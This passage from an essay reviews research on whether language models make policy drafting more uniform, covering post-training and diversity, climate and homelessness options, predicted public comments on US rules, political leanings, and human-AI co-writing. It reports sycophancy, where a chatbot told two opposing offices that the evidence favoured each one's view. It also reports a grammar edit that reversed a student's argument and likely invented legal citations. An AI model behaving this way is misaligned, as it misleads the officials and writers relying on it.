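Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back further, to the base model. They began by measuring four models after each stage of post-training, using the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and 50 answers to each. The figures are average similarities, so higher numbers mean less variety:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After direct preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
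|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages add only a modest amount. That is a fair reading for Olmo 3 but much less convincing for Tülu, another open model family. When similarities are converted to distances, direct preference optimisation removed about a third of Tülu's remaining variety, compared with about 14% of Olmo's. The smaller Tülu model's similarity before preference tuning, 0.706, is also roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers that contained different ideas, so that model may not have converged much by then.

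This comparison leaves out base models because they rarely answer requests coherently without special prompts. To test them, Fortier and colleagues asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When a base model was given only the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" to complete, it produced many different comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same phrase, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

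No training took place between those two results. Four words in the voice of a helpful assistant were enough to make a varied base model repetitive. The base model's diversity therefore depends on what sort of document it is completing, so there is no single level of diversity for post-training to reduce. Adding examples also changed how varied the answers were. Llama gave rivers 82% of the time after three familiar metaphors, but only 27% of the time after three less conventional ones, when its answers included 26 comparisons other than the river and the thief.

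Fortier and colleagues also tested whether supervised fine-tuning could create a new favourite comparison. They taught the Llama base model the format using about 1,000 example answers, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The model then used its favourite comparison in 39% of answers on average across the five topics. Adding one example of that favourite for each topic raised the average to 69%. A single example of an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but the model began using the sandwich comparison after five to seven repetitions. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a pattern, but this takes more examples than strengthening one the model already has.

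Commercial training sets can repeat the same content often enough to shape what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Thousands of example answers recommending rent subsidies could probably give a model a similar habit of recommending them in housing policy drafts.

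The base models may also have learned some of their preferences from chatbot text, which is now common online. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's original training included more of this text, or similar text. They didn't examine the training data, so their experiments can't separate preferences learned from human writing from those learned from chatbots. The experiments also covered only five metaphor topics, so they provide limited evidence about policy options.

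### Rare answers and missing ones

A tuned model may still be able to produce unusual ideas that it rarely offers. At the optimum of the tuning formula, every answer that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a task called for several options equally often, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the correct distribution. The study traces the failure to post-training.

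For some tasks, the odds of the model choosing its top option over the alternatives exceeded a million to one. The alternatives still exist inside the model, but in practice regenerating the response won't produce them. Changing the request can work better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model fell from 22.5% as a base model to 5.3% after direct preference optimisation. It recovered to about 15% when the researchers asked for several answers with their probabilities.

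Preference tuning therefore probably doesn't remove the idea of landlord regulation from a model. An official who asks about it by name will get a competent answer, but this is little help to an official who relies on the model to suggest it.

### How much of the loss belongs to preference tuning

The answers a tuned model favours seem to come from its base model. The tuning formula and the metaphor experiments both suggest this, because training strengthens common answers much more easily than it creates new ones. Post-training can still change how the answers rank. In Llama 3.1, the leading metaphor for some topics changed between the base model and the finished assistant, and Peter and colleagues found that base and post-trained models differed greatly in which solutions to homelessness they favoured.

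Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the measurable narrowing in Olmo 3, the only model here with a full comparison from base to finished assistant on many tasks. Preference tuning added between almost nothing and about a third of the total. Its effect looks larger in Tülu, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. Differences in training data may explain why these results differ, so none of them can be treated as the general rule.

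Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared models with target sets of answers and found that the models' answers could be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. This is another reason to compare a model with the officials it is supposed to help rather than with its base version.

There is much stronger evidence that preference-tuned models give a narrow range of answers than that preference tuning made them narrow. The cause matters to developers but not to officials who use a finished assistant, since they experience the combined effect of all the training stages. If a model had already lost most of its variety by imitating two other models, collecting better preference data would do little to help.

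Nobody has made this comparison at each training stage on policy questions. Peter and colleagues used a policy question but compared only base models with finished ones, while the studies that separate the stages used colours, metaphors, code and general chat. One can reasonably expect similar results for policy options, since a list of homelessness measures is at least as open-ended as a metaphor, though the proportions could be quite different.

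### Whether the quality filter settles the dispute

Shypula and colleagues are right that an official can't use a bad answer, and their result weakens any argument that assumes all of a base model's variety is valuable. For one official with time to read many answers, the number of different usable options is close to the right measure, and preference tuning may well increase it.

But counting usable options one city at a time, like grading briefs one at a time, can't show whether ten cities all received the same list, so it doesn't address the worry about shared models.

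The filter also needs a definition of quality, and a policy can't be checked by running it, as a program can. A language model could judge quality, as one did for prose in Shypula and colleagues' study. But a model trained on human preferences might well favor familiar ideas, as people do. It could then give a low score to an unusual but workable plan for licensing landlords, and the plan would be excluded as a poor answer instead of being counted as a lost idea. Human experts would be better judges, provided they didn't all come from the same profession.

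## Whether models leave out policy options that people raise

An official can't tell what a model's list of options leaves out without something to compare it with. Two large studies make such comparisons. One compared post-trained models with base models, and the other compared models with comments that members of the public sent to American federal agencies. Neither study used the right human baseline, because officials didn't write the base models' answers or most of the comments, but the two studies are the most direct evidence available.

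### Climate solutions before and after post-training

Peter and colleagues ran the homelessness test, in which post-trained models favoured basic income and rarely mentioned landlord reform, as a check on a larger study of climate change. They tested three versions of each of eight open model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo: a base model of roughly 8 billion parameters, a post-trained model of similar size, and a much larger post-trained model. They also tested four fast, inexpensive models that were current in early 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, and ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained further to answer questions about climate.

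Each of the 29 models answered 64 versions of one request, 50 times per version, giving 92,800 answers. A typical version asked for a sentence on the most promising solution to the climate crisis. A language model then extracted short key terms from the answers. Starting from automatic clusters, the researchers sorted a sample of 12,000 terms into 48 topics by hand. They gave each remaining term the most common topic among its nearest neighbours. They checked the assignments by hand and found that almost nine in ten were right.

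They measure spread as the mean pairwise distance between the key terms in a model's 50 answers to one request, counting a term each time it appears. Suppose the answers yield "solar power" three times and "carbon tax" once, and the two terms are 0.6 apart. Three of the six pairs are identical and three are 0.6 apart, so the spread is 0.3. A model that keeps repeating one term therefore scores low, even if it occasionally mentions another.

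Base models had the widest spread, and the large post-trained models had the narrowest. The four newer models had a slightly wider spread than the large post-trained models, but no wider than the small post-trained ones.

The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the base models. The probability rises by much less than the odds. For example, if a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, a large post-trained model would mention them in about 92%. The odds of mentioning nuclear energy fell about sevenfold after post-training. Two broader topics, "socio-political approaches" and "alternative economic systems", also became much rarer.

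### How much of the loss is a loss of options

Some of the ideas that disappeared were not policy options. The most common terms under "socio-political approaches" were "collective action", "systemic change" and "political will", which are not measures a government can adopt. "Alternative economic systems" included green finance and basic income, which governments can adopt. Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes, which other researchers had already found in human writing about climate. They argue that this bias hides social changes that may cut emissions faster. Their worry is reasonable, because a diagnosis of the problem can lead someone to a policy option, but the loss of general terms is a weaker finding than the loss of a specific measure.

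In the homelessness result, the topic that fell sharply, "landlordship reform", covered terms such as "amend landlord laws" and "abolition of landlordism". The researchers counted tenant protections and rent control separately, so the fall doesn't show that post-trained models avoid regulating landlords in general. In the same test, the odds for pension reform fell about 27-fold and the odds for retraining workers rose 11-fold.

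Findings about which policy options models leave out can quickly become outdated. The four newer models mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the older post-trained models did, so a department's warning to staff that model-written lists omit it would soon have been wrong. The newer models also promoted carbon pricing more, but they mentioned alternative economic systems even less.

Parts of the design probably affected the size of the differences. The post-trained models received a plain instruction to describe a solution, while the base models had to continue a sentence that began "If I had to describe", which sounds like the start of a personal opinion. Fortier and colleagues found that four words of preamble could make a base model's metaphors far more repetitive, so the wording may explain some of the gap here. The study also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from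 those of the rest of post-training.

Every request also contained the word "concrete", as in "the best concrete solution", and some models responded as if it meant the building material. One post-trained model recommended a reinforced concrete structure for surviving climate change. A reader would not count that answer as a policy option, but the measurements still included its key terms.

Peter and colleagues consider base models a conservative baseline because these models already compress the range of human opinion. If so, the true narrowing is larger than they measured. That may hold for the general public, but the range of ideas among officials in a climate ministry could be narrower than a base model's. These officials share training and sources, and few would answer the question as one base model did, by pleading for everybody to eat plants.

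### What brainstorming and a specialised model recovered

The researchers also tried a longer conversation with the four newer models. They asked for 15 ideas, told the model to make them bolder and more different, and then repeated the original request for a single sentence. The final answers were more varied. Renewable energy and energy efficiency became less dominant, and alternative economic systems reappeared in some answers, though most still left them out. Clean transport became rarer.

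Only the final sentence counted towards the results, but an official would probably keep the list. In the conversation printed in the paper, the first list of 15 included carbon pricing, but the model dropped it when making the list bolder and didn't restore it in the final sentence. The first list also included two entries about concrete and cement, so the misreading may explain some of the added variety.

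ClimateGPT had the widest spread of any model apart from the base models, and its topics stayed closest to theirs, although it too neglected some of them. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialised models, but one model is not enough evidence for that. Bigger models were less varied in this study, so ClimateGPT's size (13 billion parameters) may explain part of its advantage over the large models.

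None of these models could search the web, although many office assistants now can. Peter and colleagues cite *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, in which Wright and colleagues (2026) found that 27 models produced a much narrower set of claims than a basic web search. A search is close to what a hurried official would have done before chatbots, so it is a fairer baseline than a base model. But an official would take a narrower range of claims from a search than it returns, because some of the claims are false and few officials read past the first page.

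### Comments on American rules

Before a US federal agency finalises a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones from 44 agencies. The analysis draws on less evidence than that total suggests. About 30.6 million comments went to the Federal Communications Commission, and the researchers haven't yet matched those to the rules they address. Many others were copies of form letters, including one campaign of about 98,000 nearly identical submissions, which the researchers collapsed into a single entry.

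The comments matter because agencies use them. The researchers took 1,000 cases in which a comment addressed a provision that the agency later changed or added. A language model judged that the final rule had adopted the commenter's wording in about 14% of these cases. In one case, the aviation regulator proposed to restrict an area of airspace on weekdays with a week's notice. A commenter pointed out that the area would be in use on fewer than 36 days a year and suggested temporary restrictions instead. Making that suggestion required knowing how the airspace would be used. The final rule capped use at 36 days.

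Spangher and colleagues tested five language models on 558 proposed rules that had drawn comments on specific provisions. They gave each model a short summary of each provision and asked what comments the public was likely to submit, with a reminder to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts. Predicting public reaction is part of drafting a rule, but the test didn't ask for the models' best advice. The summaries also left out the agency's reasons for the rule, which human commenters could read and dispute.

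The scoring compared claims, meaning specific points about a provision. For each model claim, a program found the three most similar human claims about the same rule. GPT-4o mini then labelled each pair as making the same point, opposing points, related points or different points. A person who reviewed 52 of the pairs without seeing the labels agreed with GPT-4o mini on 87% of them.

### How much the models reproduced

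In a single run, the share of human claims that a model also made ranged from 27% for GPT-4o mini to 40% for GPT-5 mini, so the models missed well over half. Their true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because each model claim could match at most three human claims. A model that wrote 46 claims could cover no more than 138, however many people had commented.

The models raised more points than a single commenter but missed much of what the public as a whole raised. The average comment in the test contained about three claims that the researchers could link to a provision, while GPT-5 mini typically wrote 46 per rule and covered 40% of what all the commenters had said. A lone official preparing for a consultation would learn a lot from that list. Law firms wrote mostly about legal authority, companies about costs, and unions about safety and jobs, so the full range of concerns came from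 the mix of commenters. This is consistent with the view that models widen what one drafter considers, and also with the view that they can't replace a crowd.

Several other percentages in the paper are easy to confuse with this one. The abstract reports that 18% to 30% of model feedback aligns with human comments. That is the reverse measure, the share of a model's claims that some person also made, averaged so that every rule counts equally. Counting every claim equally gives 15% to 19%. A range of 21% to 33% also appears, because it includes model claims that directly contradict a commenter. The table divides 100 claims from each of three models:

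| What happened to the model's claims | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the same point as at least one commenter | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Only contradicted commenters | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Shared a topic with a comment but made another point | 61 | 62 | 55 |
| Resembled no comment | 15 | 17 | 15 |

### Claims that no commenter made

About three quarters of the models' claims had no direct counterpart among the comments. These could be good ideas that the public missed, or filler.

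The models' match rate of 15% to 19% doesn't prove that their unmatched claims are filler, because people also make points that nobody else makes. Provisions that drew any comments typically drew two comments. Spangher and colleagues don't report how often one person's claims match another's, so the models' rate can't be compared with a human one.

The mix of claims suggests that many of GPT-5 mini's were generic. Of its claims, 60% were procedural, such as a complaint that a provision was unclear, compared with 16% of human claims. Appeals to values such as fairness made up 4.5% of its claims and 27% of people's. Arguments from experience made up less than 1%, compared with nearly 6%. The model proposed changing the rule in 86% of its claims and opposed a provision in only 5%, while people opposed provisions in 30% of theirs. It therefore seldom predicted that anyone would ask the government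 to drop a proposal, which is always an option.

Models' comments were also spread much more evenly across each rule. They covered 78% to 99% of a rule's provisions, while those of all the human commenters together covered 46%. More than half of the provisions that GPT-5 mini commented on had received no human comments, which explains many of its unmatched claims. The number of claims it wrote also didn't depend much on how controversial the rule was. An agency that relied on a model's list of claims could easily miss that two provisions out of forty had infuriated people.

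A model that gives every clause equal attention might catch gaps that people miss. For example, if a city's draft rent subsidy ordinance doesn't say how quickly a landlord must answer an application, tenants may not notice until the ordinance takes effect. Catching that gap would improve the chosen option without adding a new one. Researchers could test whether the unmatched claims contain anything better by mixing them with human claims and asking officials to rate them without knowing which were which, but nobody has done this with the DOCKET claims.

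More specific wording doesn't necessarily mean better information. In a side experiment, a prompt for legally grounded comments raised the share of model claims that cited a statute from 1% to 86%, compared with 16% of people's claims. Spangher and colleagues think many of the citations were probably invented. When they instead gave GPT-5 facts extracted from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a human claim rose from 18% to 25%, but the share of human claims it covered fell from 38% to 29%.

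Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads models to answer as agency lawyers would, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a base model might well do the same, and preference tuning would not be the main cause. They tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether a base model would answer this way.

### Government, industry and labour unions

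The abstract of *DOCKET* also reports that most models align with government and agree least with labour unions, overlapping with up to 68% of government commenters' claims and as little as 26% of unions'. These percentages are based only on claims that a model either repeated or contradicted. If a model repeated four of 100 union claims, contradicted six and left out the other 90, its agreement score would be 40%, although it had reproduced only 4% of the claims.

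Comparing how often models match different groups' claims is a better way to see whether one group's concerns go missing. After adjusting for which rules each group comments on, Spangher and colleagues found little difference. Every group's share of the matched claims was within about 4% of what chance would predict. The models missed a great deal of what unions said and about as much of what companies said.

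The disagreement with unions is real but hard to interpret. About three quarters of union claims concern safety, compared with only 6% of model claims, and this difference explains roughly half of the gap. The researchers also ran human claims from the same agency's other rules through the same process, and those claims also agreed with unions less often (14% of the time) than with other groups (23% to 36%). The paper's main text says that model claims disagree with unions more than human claims do, but its appendix concludes that they don't. The appendix has the better evidence, though it rests on 112 pairs of claims, and a direct comparison within the same rules had only six.

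The scores are also not very reliable. When four other models rechecked pairs that GPT-4o mini had labelled as opposing, they confirmed between 18% and 33% of the labels and classified most of the rest as merely related. Two other judging models still measured less agreement with unions than with other groups.

Asking a model to write as a union representative changed the stance it took more than the points it made. Combining seven such roles raised GPT-5's coverage of human claims from 38% to 60%, mainly because it wrote about three times as many claims. Claims written in the union role were hardly more likely to match real union claims than claims written in other roles. A housing official who asks a chatbot to play a tenant will probably get a brief that is more sympathetic to tenants, but it may not include the problem they would have raised.

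### Models as judges of options

A model can also narrow the options after somebody else has listed them, if officials ask it which ones to keep. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, tested how models weigh the effects of economic policies. He described five decisions, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform, and varied seven forecast outcomes between a higher and a lower value. GPT-4o mini scored each of the resulting 640 scenarios 100 times, on a scale from 0 ("definitely reject") to 100 ("definitely adopt").

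High unemployment lowered the score by 16 points on average. Environmental harm and rising inequality each lowered it by about 14, financial instability by 13, public debt by 9 and inflation by 7. Faster growth raised it by only 3. Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested on the stimulus alone, also reacted most strongly to unemployment.

Those weights depend on the sizes of the changes that Chupilkin chose. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, ranged from a two-point fall to a two-point rise, while growth ranged from 0.5 to 2 percentage points above the baseline. The results therefore don't show that the model gave inequality five times the priority of growth. The models are also well out of date. The agreement between different companies' models is more relevant to policy drafting. If ten finance ministries started with different lists of policies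 and asked similar models to shorten them, they could all keep the same kinds of policy.

Some models also seem to favour existing government policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) summarises a study in which six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time. When the researchers presented the same trade-off as a new policy, support fell to about 34%. The chatbots' advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear bias. Caution about new policies can be sensible, since changing a programme costs money and an existing one has at least proved workable. But a gap that large could keep landlord regulation off a shortlist in a city that has never tried it, even though a chatbot recommended keeping the rules in a city that already had them.

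Studies of elections and referendums suggest that the models' leanings depend on the question. Surveys of abstract political statements have usually placed chatbots on the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked them to vote. Models that looked progressive on abstract statements were closer to the centre on actual proposals. Some models also answered differently depending on the language of the question. Drafting usually concerns actual proposals, so the voting results are probably a better guide than the surveys.

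Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a similar result from Sweden. Researchers had six models complete 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, then compared the roughly 148,000 texts with the positions the parliamentary parties took in that autumn's election campaign. Most models usually took positions near the middle. Grok was the exception and differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The models behind ChatGPT mostly produced neutral texts.

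Text that is centrist on average can cover a wide or a narrow range of options. A neutral text on nationalising schools might give the best case for each side, which would help an official, or it might avoid the question. The Swiss and Swedish studies both supplied the issue, so neither shows whether a model would suggest nationalising schools unprompted.

### What models will argue when asked

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured both the position a model takes by default and the range of positions it can be prompted to argue. They had 27 models write short essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. Each model wrote first without a role and then in eight extreme political roles, such as that of a right-wing authoritarian. Another model rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. The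 study measured a model's range by the area its positions enclosed on the two scales.

That area ranged from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and most models covered less than half. Newer models generally covered more. Llama rose from 1.7% in version 2 to 50.6% in version 4, and OpenAI's models rose from 23.6% to 62.5%. Few models would argue for extreme authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

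Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest range but still leaned clearly left and liberal when it wasn't assigned a role. An official could have got a free-market housing plan from it by asking for one, but might not have seen one otherwise. The wider range of newer models is therefore little help to officials who don't know what to ask for. A model may also cover a small area of the political map either because it plays a role badly or because it refuses to argue the position, and this test can't distinguish the two. Political range is also only loosely related to the range of policy options, because subsidies to tenants and subsidies to landlords may occupy the same place on the map.

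### When the answer follows the asker

In all of these tests, the models received little or no information about who was asking, but officials often provide more. Some of the government guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed recommends adding context, such as which minister a briefing is for, and AlgorithmWatch's own tests show the effect this can have.

In the test where the chatbot reversed its reading of the evidence, the user was a policy analyst preparing for a hearing on AI regulation in the German parliament. The analyst asked for replies to two emails, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution, with "medium confidence" each time.

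Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's wrote that it worried about the burden on companies. The prompt also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Although both emails asked for an evidence-based answer, the chatbot's replies show sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answer to what the user seems to want. They don't show that a politician's name alone changes the evidence, because the chatbot may have been responding to the stated opinions. AlgorithmWatch also stresses that its tests were small.

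Sycophancy works against convergence, since two offices with opposing views get opposing briefs. Whether it adds any options is another matter. Suppose one housing office already favours regulating landlords and another already favours rent subsidies:

| What each office receives | First office considers | Second office considers | Different options in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model's advice | Regulation | Subsidies | 2 |
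| A flattering answer | Regulation | Subsidies | 2 |
| The same single answer | Subsidies | Subsidies | 1 |
| The same list of both | Regulation, subsidies | Regulation, subsidies | 2 |

The flattering model preserves the existing variety, which is better than replacing it with one answer. But each office gets back the option it started with, along with a claim that the evidence supports it. Only the identical list gives both offices something new to consider, even though it looks like the most uniform advice. A measure of similarity between briefs would therefore rank these outcomes in the wrong order for an official who wants more options.

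Another of AlgorithmWatch's tests suggests that models may underrate ideas from unexpected sources. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power, changing only the organisation named as its source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to an economics institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. The model's output described it as highly implausible that the foundation would make this argument.

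The suspicion was reasonable, since the testers had swapped the names themselves. But people often find an argument more convincing when it comes from someone who would normally oppose it. If a landlords' association asked a city to regulate landlords more strictly, an experienced official would want to know why. A model that scored the proposal lower for being out of character could remove it from the shortlist before an official had the chance to ask.

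## Whether people who write with models converge in ideas and opinions

How much a model's suggestions make officials' briefs alike depends on how much the officials edit those suggestions. Since 2023, researchers have studied this by asking people to write with and without a model's help. Most participants were online workers, freelance writers or volunteers who wrote essays, stories and sales pitches, so applying the results to officials is mostly an inference, although one large study of opinions used real policy proposals.

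### Essays with a base model and a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important. The writer worked alone on one essay, with the base model GPT-3 on another, and with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, on the third. When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times in each essay written with a model, but they could reject them all. The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

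Writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of suggestions from each, and each model wrote about a third of the finished text. Padmakumar and He then had another model summarise every essay as a list of about seven key points, and compared the lists:

| | Written alone | With the base model | With the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
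| Unique key points, merging only close matches | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Unique key points, merging looser matches too | 54% | 51% | 49% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions offered | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The similarity score depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, so it partly measures wording. A score based on embeddings showed the same pattern.

Essays written with the tuned model were about 8% more alike than essays written alone, while the base model's increase of about 3% could easily be due to chance. The effect is small, and the reported significance somewhat overstates the evidence for it, because the main test treats the essays as independent although only 38 people wrote them. The experiment compares a base model with a finished one, so it measures the effect of post-training as a whole.

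The keystroke logs recorded which text came from the model and which from the writer. Key points from the tuned model resembled each other more than key points from the base model did, but the writers' own points were about equally varied with either model. On this evidence, if an official takes two options from a chatbot and adds three of their own, only the chatbot's two make the brief more like other people's.

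That conclusion needs some caution, because the comparison can't detect an effect that both models share. If getting any suggestion leads people to drop an idea they would have had, both groups would show this equally. Padmakumar and He couldn't fairly compare the points of writers who got help with those in essays written alone, because writers who get help write only part of an essay. The researchers could compare the writers' phrasing with unaided essays, and it didn't change.

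### Individual gain and collective loss

People may have good reasons to use a model even if it makes their work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

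Readers rated stories about 8% more novel and 9% more useful when the writers had access to five ideas than when they had no help. "Useful" meant suited to the audience and likely to make a publishable book. Writers who had scored lowest on a short word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained little.

But the aided stories were more alike than the unaided ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the others by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Either increase was roughly a tenth of the range of scores for unaided stories, which was about 8 points. Offering five ideas helped individual writers more than offering one, but the stories were almost as similar. Few people offered five ideas asked for all of them, and the average writer in that group asked for between two and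 three.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A hurried housing official is in a similar position, because asking a model for a list of options saves time and the official isn't harmed if ten cities together consider fewer options. The two cases differ in that a rent subsidy, unlike a story, doesn't lose value if people have seen it before.

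The gain to individual writers might shrink as more people use models. Each reader in the experiment rated six random stories from a mix of aided and unaided writing. A mayor who had read only chatbot-assisted briefs for a year might find the same ideas less impressive.

### Supplying the idea or polishing it

Doshi and Hauser's writers got help at the start, but an official could list the options first and ask a model only to improve the prose. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether this difference matters. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors in one of three ways: alone, with a model that suggested both a metaphor and an explanation of it, or with a model that helped only to explain a metaphor they had already thought of. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average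 of the others, so lower numbers mean more variety:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Model supplied the idea | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Model helped with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the model supplied them, but hardly changed when it only polished the explanation. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the polished texts were clearly more alike than the unaided ones. Polishing had therefore made people's expression more uniform while leaving their ideas varied. Here too, individual writers had a reason to let the model supply the idea despite the narrower range, because 351 independent raters found the resulting metaphors more creative.

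Without a model, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. That gap nearly vanished when the model supplied the ideas, although a direct test of whether the model narrowed the gap was inconclusive. If the same happens in policy drafting, a department that recruits people from many backgrounds will lose some of the benefit if they all start from the same list of model-generated ideas.

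Dong and Yakura gave three models a persona for each participant, with details such as age, education and first language, and had the models do the same task as the participants. Every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one from people who had used a model's ideas. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% of the diversity of people writing alone.

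Polishing can still change ideas if the model is free to rewrite the text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay by hand after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to three commercial models. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and mostly moved the essays in the same direction, even when the instructions asked only for grammar corrections.

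Some of that movement probably reflects style, since embeddings depend on wording as well as meaning. But one of the grammar edits clearly changed the argument. A student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready for them. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and added that America would need to introduce the cars efficiently to enjoy their advantages. An official who asked for a grammar check on advice against rent subsidies would want to check that the edit hadn't changed the advice.

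Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, found that whether AI rewriting makes essays more alike depends on the feature measured. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about limiting car use in cities and about the US Electoral College. The essays became much more alike in how they linked their points, and variation in that score fell by 70% to 78%. Scores for the number of perspectives considered became more spread out. This is mildly encouraging evidence from two real policy questions, but essays can get different scores for perspectives while drawing on the same few arguments. Students also took no part in the rewriting, so they could not reject changes.

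A model can also make each text more varied while drawing everyone towards the same kind of material. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which the average story mixed 3.45 genres when people wrote without AI and 4.07 when the model did most of the creative work. The latter stories also relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. A policy brief on homelessness could similarly cover more kinds of programme but leave out what the official writing it learned from an afternoon in a shelter.

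### Model ideas compared with other people's ideas

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct contrary evidence. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries saw a few example ideas, then thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. In some groups, all the examples came from earlier participants in the same group, while in others a few or many came from ChatGPT. Each group's answers then became examples for the next participants.

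Groups that saw many ChatGPT ideas produced a more varied set of answers than groups that saw only human ones, and their variety grew faster. A small number of ChatGPT ideas made no clear difference. Individual answers weren't more creative in any of the groups.

This result seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser's, perhaps because the two experiments used different baselines. Doshi and Hauser compared people who could get a model's ideas with people who worked alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw a model's ideas with people who saw each other's. A group that keeps reusing its own suggestions may well gain variety from an outside source, even a repetitive one. American states often copy their neighbours or other states run by the same party, so Ashkinaze and colleagues' baseline is arguably closer to how governments work.

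Participants also had to produce an idea of their own after glancing at some examples, whereas an official can paste a chatbot's answer straight into a brief. Many of the volunteers came from communities of writers, other creative professionals and AI enthusiasts, who may be unusually keen to avoid repeating an example. People may also borrow more when the task is hard, and a policy problem like homelessness is much harder than finding a new use for a shoe. Participants who knew which ideas came from AI were more likely to adopt them for difficult objects, though the experiment used only five objects.

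*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also found that convergence depends on the source of the help. People wrote one creative and one argumentative essay, and another model extracted the main points. People helped by one model had more similar ideas than people who wrote without help, while the ideas of people helped by two models were about as varied as those of the unaided writers. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, probably because many of the others were bots. Losing so many participants can make the groups less comparable, so the result needs repeating.

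### Writers with a reason to be original

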